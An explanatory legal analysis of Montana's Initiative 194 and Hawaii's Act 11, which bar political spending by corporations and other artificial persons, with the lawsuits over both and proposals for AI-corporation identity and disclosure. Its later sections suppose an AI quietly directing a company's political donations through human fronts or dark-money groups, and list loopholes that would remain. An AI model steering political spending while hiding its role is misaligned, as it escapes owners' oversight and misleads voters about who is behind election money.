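The Center for American Progress paper that set out the theory argues that without the power to spend, "the right to do so has no meaning", according to KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*.

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it. But he ruled against New Hampshire because the state had tried to rewrite an existing charter. States responded by reserving the right to change the charters they issue, and Montana's new law relies on that right.

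### What Montana's Initiative 194 bars

Montana voters approved Initiative 194, known as the Montana Plan, on November 3, 2026, with about 65 percent in favor. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the full text.

The initiative applies to "artificial persons", meaning entities that owe their existence, legal status or limited liability to state law. The ballot summary lists corporations, partnerships, trusts, non-profits, trade associations and unincorporated associations. None of them may pay money or anything else of value to support or oppose a candidate, party or political committee in an election in Montana, or spend on ballot questions.

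A company formed elsewhere must obey the same rule if it does business or holds property in Montana. The initiative treats financing or directing political spending there as doing business in the state, and the company cannot argue otherwise.

Individuals acting for themselves, government bodies and political committees are exempt. So is genuine news, commentary and editorial content, unless a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls the publisher.

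If a company breaks the rule, its payment is void and it forfeits every privilege that Montana law gave it, including limited liability. To get those privileges back, it must give up the full amount it spent, certify that it will comply in future and meet any further conditions the state sets. This penalty is weaker against companies formed outside Montana. A freight broker formed in Delaware would keep the limited liability that Delaware gave it, although Montana's attorney general could still sue to stop the spending and recover the money.

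The initiative's exemption for political committees may cause trouble. Akintola writes in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending* that companies would have to send their money through such committees. The initiative seems to rule that out, because it also bars payments that support a committee. However, Montana's campaign law has treated a company that spends on an election as an "incidental" political committee, so a company might claim that it became exempt by spending. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the initiative with almost no effect.

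### How Hawaii's law differs

Hawaii acted first, when Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on May 14, 2026. Its ban begins on July 1, 2027. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) uses much the same definitions as the Montana initiative and also covers companies from other states. Penalties include suspension of the right to operate in Hawaii, loss of tax exemptions and forced dissolution, according to *Act 11*, a page by the Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, one of the groups suing over the law.

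A partial defeat in court would affect the two laws differently. If a final judgment limits Act 11's reach over out-of-state corporations in any respect, the whole act becomes invalid, presumably so that Hawaii's own companies would not face a ban that outsiders escaped. In Montana, whatever parts of the initiative survived would stay in force. An AI-controlled company might then be able to spend in Montana just because it was formed in Delaware.

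### The case against both laws

The Supreme Court has already considered something close to this theory. In *Bellotti*, Massachusetts argued that because the state creates corporations, they have only the rights it gives them. Justice Powell called that position extreme and said it conflicted with many decisions protecting corporate speech. Justice William Rehnquist was more sympathetic to the state's view of corporate powers, but no other justice joined his dissent. In *Citizens United*, the Court added that a state may not require corporations to give up free speech in exchange for advantages such as limited liability.

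Moore's supporters answer that those cases concerned limits on speech by companies that had the power to spend, while the new laws withhold the power itself. The difference is real in company law, but it is harder to see why it should matter under the First Amendment, because a company that wants to buy an advertisement is silenced either way. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026) quotes Bradley Smith, a former Republican member of the FEC, calling the approach "semantic lawyerly tricks". He also expects courts to reject a law that makes general government services depend on how recipients behave.

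In support of Act 11, Hawaii's legislators cited the rule that charities organized under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not campaign for candidates. Courts have upheld that rule because the charities receive tax benefits, but a charity can set up a related organization, without the same benefits, to speak for it. Under Act 11, a company would be unable to spend even if it gave up every tax benefit.

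Montana has lost on a similar law before. Its voters banned corporate election spending in 1912, after copper companies had dominated the state's politics for decades. Montana's highest court upheld that ban even after *Citizens United*, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 5–4 without hearing oral argument in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012). The 1912 law prohibited spending, whereas I-194 would withhold the power to spend, so the case does not settle whether I-194 is valid. It suggests, however, that the justices will be unsympathetic to a state that reaches the same result another way.

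### The lawsuits so far

Opponents sued over I-194 at 11:15 p.m. on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, a think tank, and the state Republican Party. Winger (2026) explains in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* that the party is suing because it benefits from independent spending by corporations. The case, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, is before Judge William Mercer.

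The plaintiffs argue that the initiative violates their rights to speak, associate and publish, and that its terms are too vague. Thomas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It* that they fear the initiative could punish routine work such as scoring legislators' votes.

In Hawaii, the Grassroot Institute sued in June and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in September. The Chamber argues that the state cannot silence businesses, non-profits and trade associations on elections and ballot questions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases. She heard arguments in the first on October 13, then cancelled a November hearing in the second and chose to rule from the written briefs, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), which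 is published by a group that supports the law.

By December 5, 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on either state's law.

Hawaii may also lack an enthusiastic defender for the law. Attorney General Anne Lopez, a defendant in both suits, had warned legislators that the bill was "likely impossible to defend". Green announced in November that he would not reappoint her. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urged state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

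### What the laws would do to an AI-controlled company

Suppose the freight broker's AI tries to have the company give $200,000 to a group supporting a candidate for governor of Montana. Under I-194, the payment would be illegal whether the AI had advised, decided or held formal office. The state would need to prove only that the company paid, not how many companies the AI controlled or whether a human manager had read the memo.

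Sending the money through a dark money group would not make it lawful, because a non-profit is also an artificial person. The company might still hide the payment that way, so the state would need to trace the money. It could stop tracing once it found that the money came from any company.

The threat of losing limited liability would give the broker's owner a strong reason to supervise her software, because she could become personally liable for the company's debts. The threat would have much less effect on Bayern's zero-member LLC, which has no owner to hold liable.

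Several ways to influence politics would remain:

- The company could lobby. The laws restrict spending on candidates, parties and ballot questions, so the AI could still send an officer to argue for a bill.
- The owner or an officer could give her own money to a candidate, even if she followed the AI's advice, as long as the company did not repay her.
- Individuals could fund a political committee and let software decide how to spend their money.
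- The company could publish. An AI can write commentary very cheaply, so the broker might start a trucking news site whose editorials endorsed candidates. Officials would have to decide whether the site was genuine journalism.

The gap for individuals could be large. The campaign against I-194, quoted by Ballotpedia, complained that billionaires from other states would keep unlimited rights to spend. A billionaire who handed her political giving to an AI would face no new limit under either law.

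The laws would also restrict many organizations that have nothing to do with AI. The Kalispell Chamber of Commerce, for example, worried that it could no longer support a local school levy. Montana and Hawaii wanted to remove corporate money from politics altogether. For lawmakers who wanted only to keep software out of elections, a ban on spending by every union, charity and family business would be a very broad measure.

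Organizers in Oregon hope to put a similar measure before voters in 2028, KTVQ reports, and legislators in at least 14 states besides Hawaii have introduced bills.

### Would they reach federal races?

I-194 covers "an election held in this state" and makes no exception for federal offices. On a plain reading, that includes Montana's U.S. Senate elections. Northern's *The Montana Plan Passed. Then Came The Lawsuit* also describes the initiative as covering federal elections.

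Federal law probably prevents that. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state laws "with respect to election to Federal office" (52 U.S.C. 30143). In *Teper v. Miller* (1996), a federal appeals court relied on this provision to stop Georgia from barring state legislators from accepting contributions to their congressional campaigns during legislative sessions.

Montana could reply that I-194 is a company law, not an election law. It could cite *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), in which another appeals court let ordinary state law determine whether a Senate candidate was personally liable for his campaign's debts. But that state law applied to debts of every kind, while I-194 concerns only political spending, so a court would probably find that federal law overrides I-194 in federal races.

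Hawaii's act seems to avoid the conflict, at least for candidates, because it uses the definition of "candidate" in the state's campaign finance law, which does not cover federal offices.

So even if I-194 survives, the freight broker could probably still give $200,000 to a super PAC that supports a Montana senator. Congress could not easily close that gap by copying the states' approach, because nearly all American companies get their powers from a state.

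### The Algorithmic Corporation

Another approach would leave companies free to spend but make it easier to identify the AI systems behind them. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a new type of company for this in *How to Count AIs* (2026). Their main concern is liability. If an AI agent defrauds someone, the victim needs to know which agent did it and who should pay. That can be hard to establish because software can copy itself, split, merge with other software or disappear.

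They distinguish two kinds of identity. A "thin" identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human, so that the law can hold that person responsible. A "thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from others and identifies it as the same agent over time. Thick identity would matter if the law tried to influence AI systems directly, since a penalty has no effect if it falls on a different agent from the one that misbehaved.

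Their Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, would have human owners and AI management, and could own property, make contracts and go to court. The owners would supply the thin identity, and the thick identity would come from incentives. An AI that needed the company's money to pursue its goals would have reason to keep control away from agents with different goals, so each A-corp should come to act like a single, stable agent. Nobody has tested this prediction in a real company.

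Neither kind of identity would reliably show who chose a political payment. Suppose the freight broker were an A-corp and gave money to a super PAC. Its thin identity would identify the owner, but an ordinary ownership record can already do that. It would not show whether she had picked the candidate, approved the AI's choice or never heard of the payment.

A thick identity would let investigators see when the same agent ran twenty companies, which would reveal that twenty apparently separate donors were following one decision-maker. But it wouldn't show who made a particular decision, because the owner of a company might have ordered one of the payments herself.

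The A-corp also has the same weakness as Delaware's proposed AIC, since an AI with a human front could keep using an ordinary LLC.

### A duty to declare AI control

A legislature could instead require every company that spends on elections to disclose who made the decision. No American law appears to require this now. California's bot law, in force since 2019, is partly similar. It forbids using an automated online account to influence a vote by misleading someone about its artificial identity, unless the account discloses that it is a bot. The law would cover bots posing as voters on social media, but not a payment from a real company to a super PAC.

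A duty to disclose whether an AI controls a company would invite arguments about where advice ends and control begins. It would be easier for the company to state which individual chose the recipient and amount of a particular payment, or that no individual did. The company could include this information in the report it already files for an independent expenditure. For a gift to a super PAC, it could give the information to the super PAC, which would include it in its own report.

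Courts would probably apply **exacting scrutiny**, the test they use for most election disclosure rules. The government must show that the rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. Since *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it must also show that the rule is narrowly tailored, though the rule need not be the least restrictive option.

In *Bonta*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. California said it needed the names to police fraud, but it had rarely used them that way. A state that required companies to declare AI control could cite a stronger interest, because the Court has long accepted that voters benefit from knowing who is behind election spending. The state might still struggle to show that the problem is real, since there are no documented cases of an AI secretly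 choosing a company's political payments.

A federal court order in Michigan suggests how such a rule could go too far. Proposal 2, which 81 percent of voters approved in November 2026, requires groups to register and disclose their finances if their advertisements mention a candidate in any way. On December 2, Judge Paul Maloney blocked that part for 28 days, which he can extend. He wrote that it seemed to cover "anyone engaged in issue discussion at any time", according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026), and that it "likely fails exacting scrutiny", according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*. He has not made a final decision.

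Maloney objected to the range of groups that had to report. A duty to declare AI control would largely avoid this objection if it applied only to companies whose spending already appears in campaign finance reports. A duty that covered every company that used AI to write about public policy would probably fail for the same reason as Michigan's rule.

Requiring a statement in the advertisement itself would be riskier. Courts allow laws that require an advertisement to name its sponsor, but a label such as "software chose this candidate" might put viewers off before they heard the argument. The company could argue that the state was forcing it to discredit its own message, and a court might then apply strict scrutiny. The more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which covers factual disclosures in commercial advertising, would probably not apply to an election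 message.

A narrow question on an existing report therefore has a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge. If the form asked who chose the recipient, a human front who knowingly gave her own name when software had made the choice could be committing a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that she knew her answer was false, which would be difficult if she had come to think of the decision as hers.
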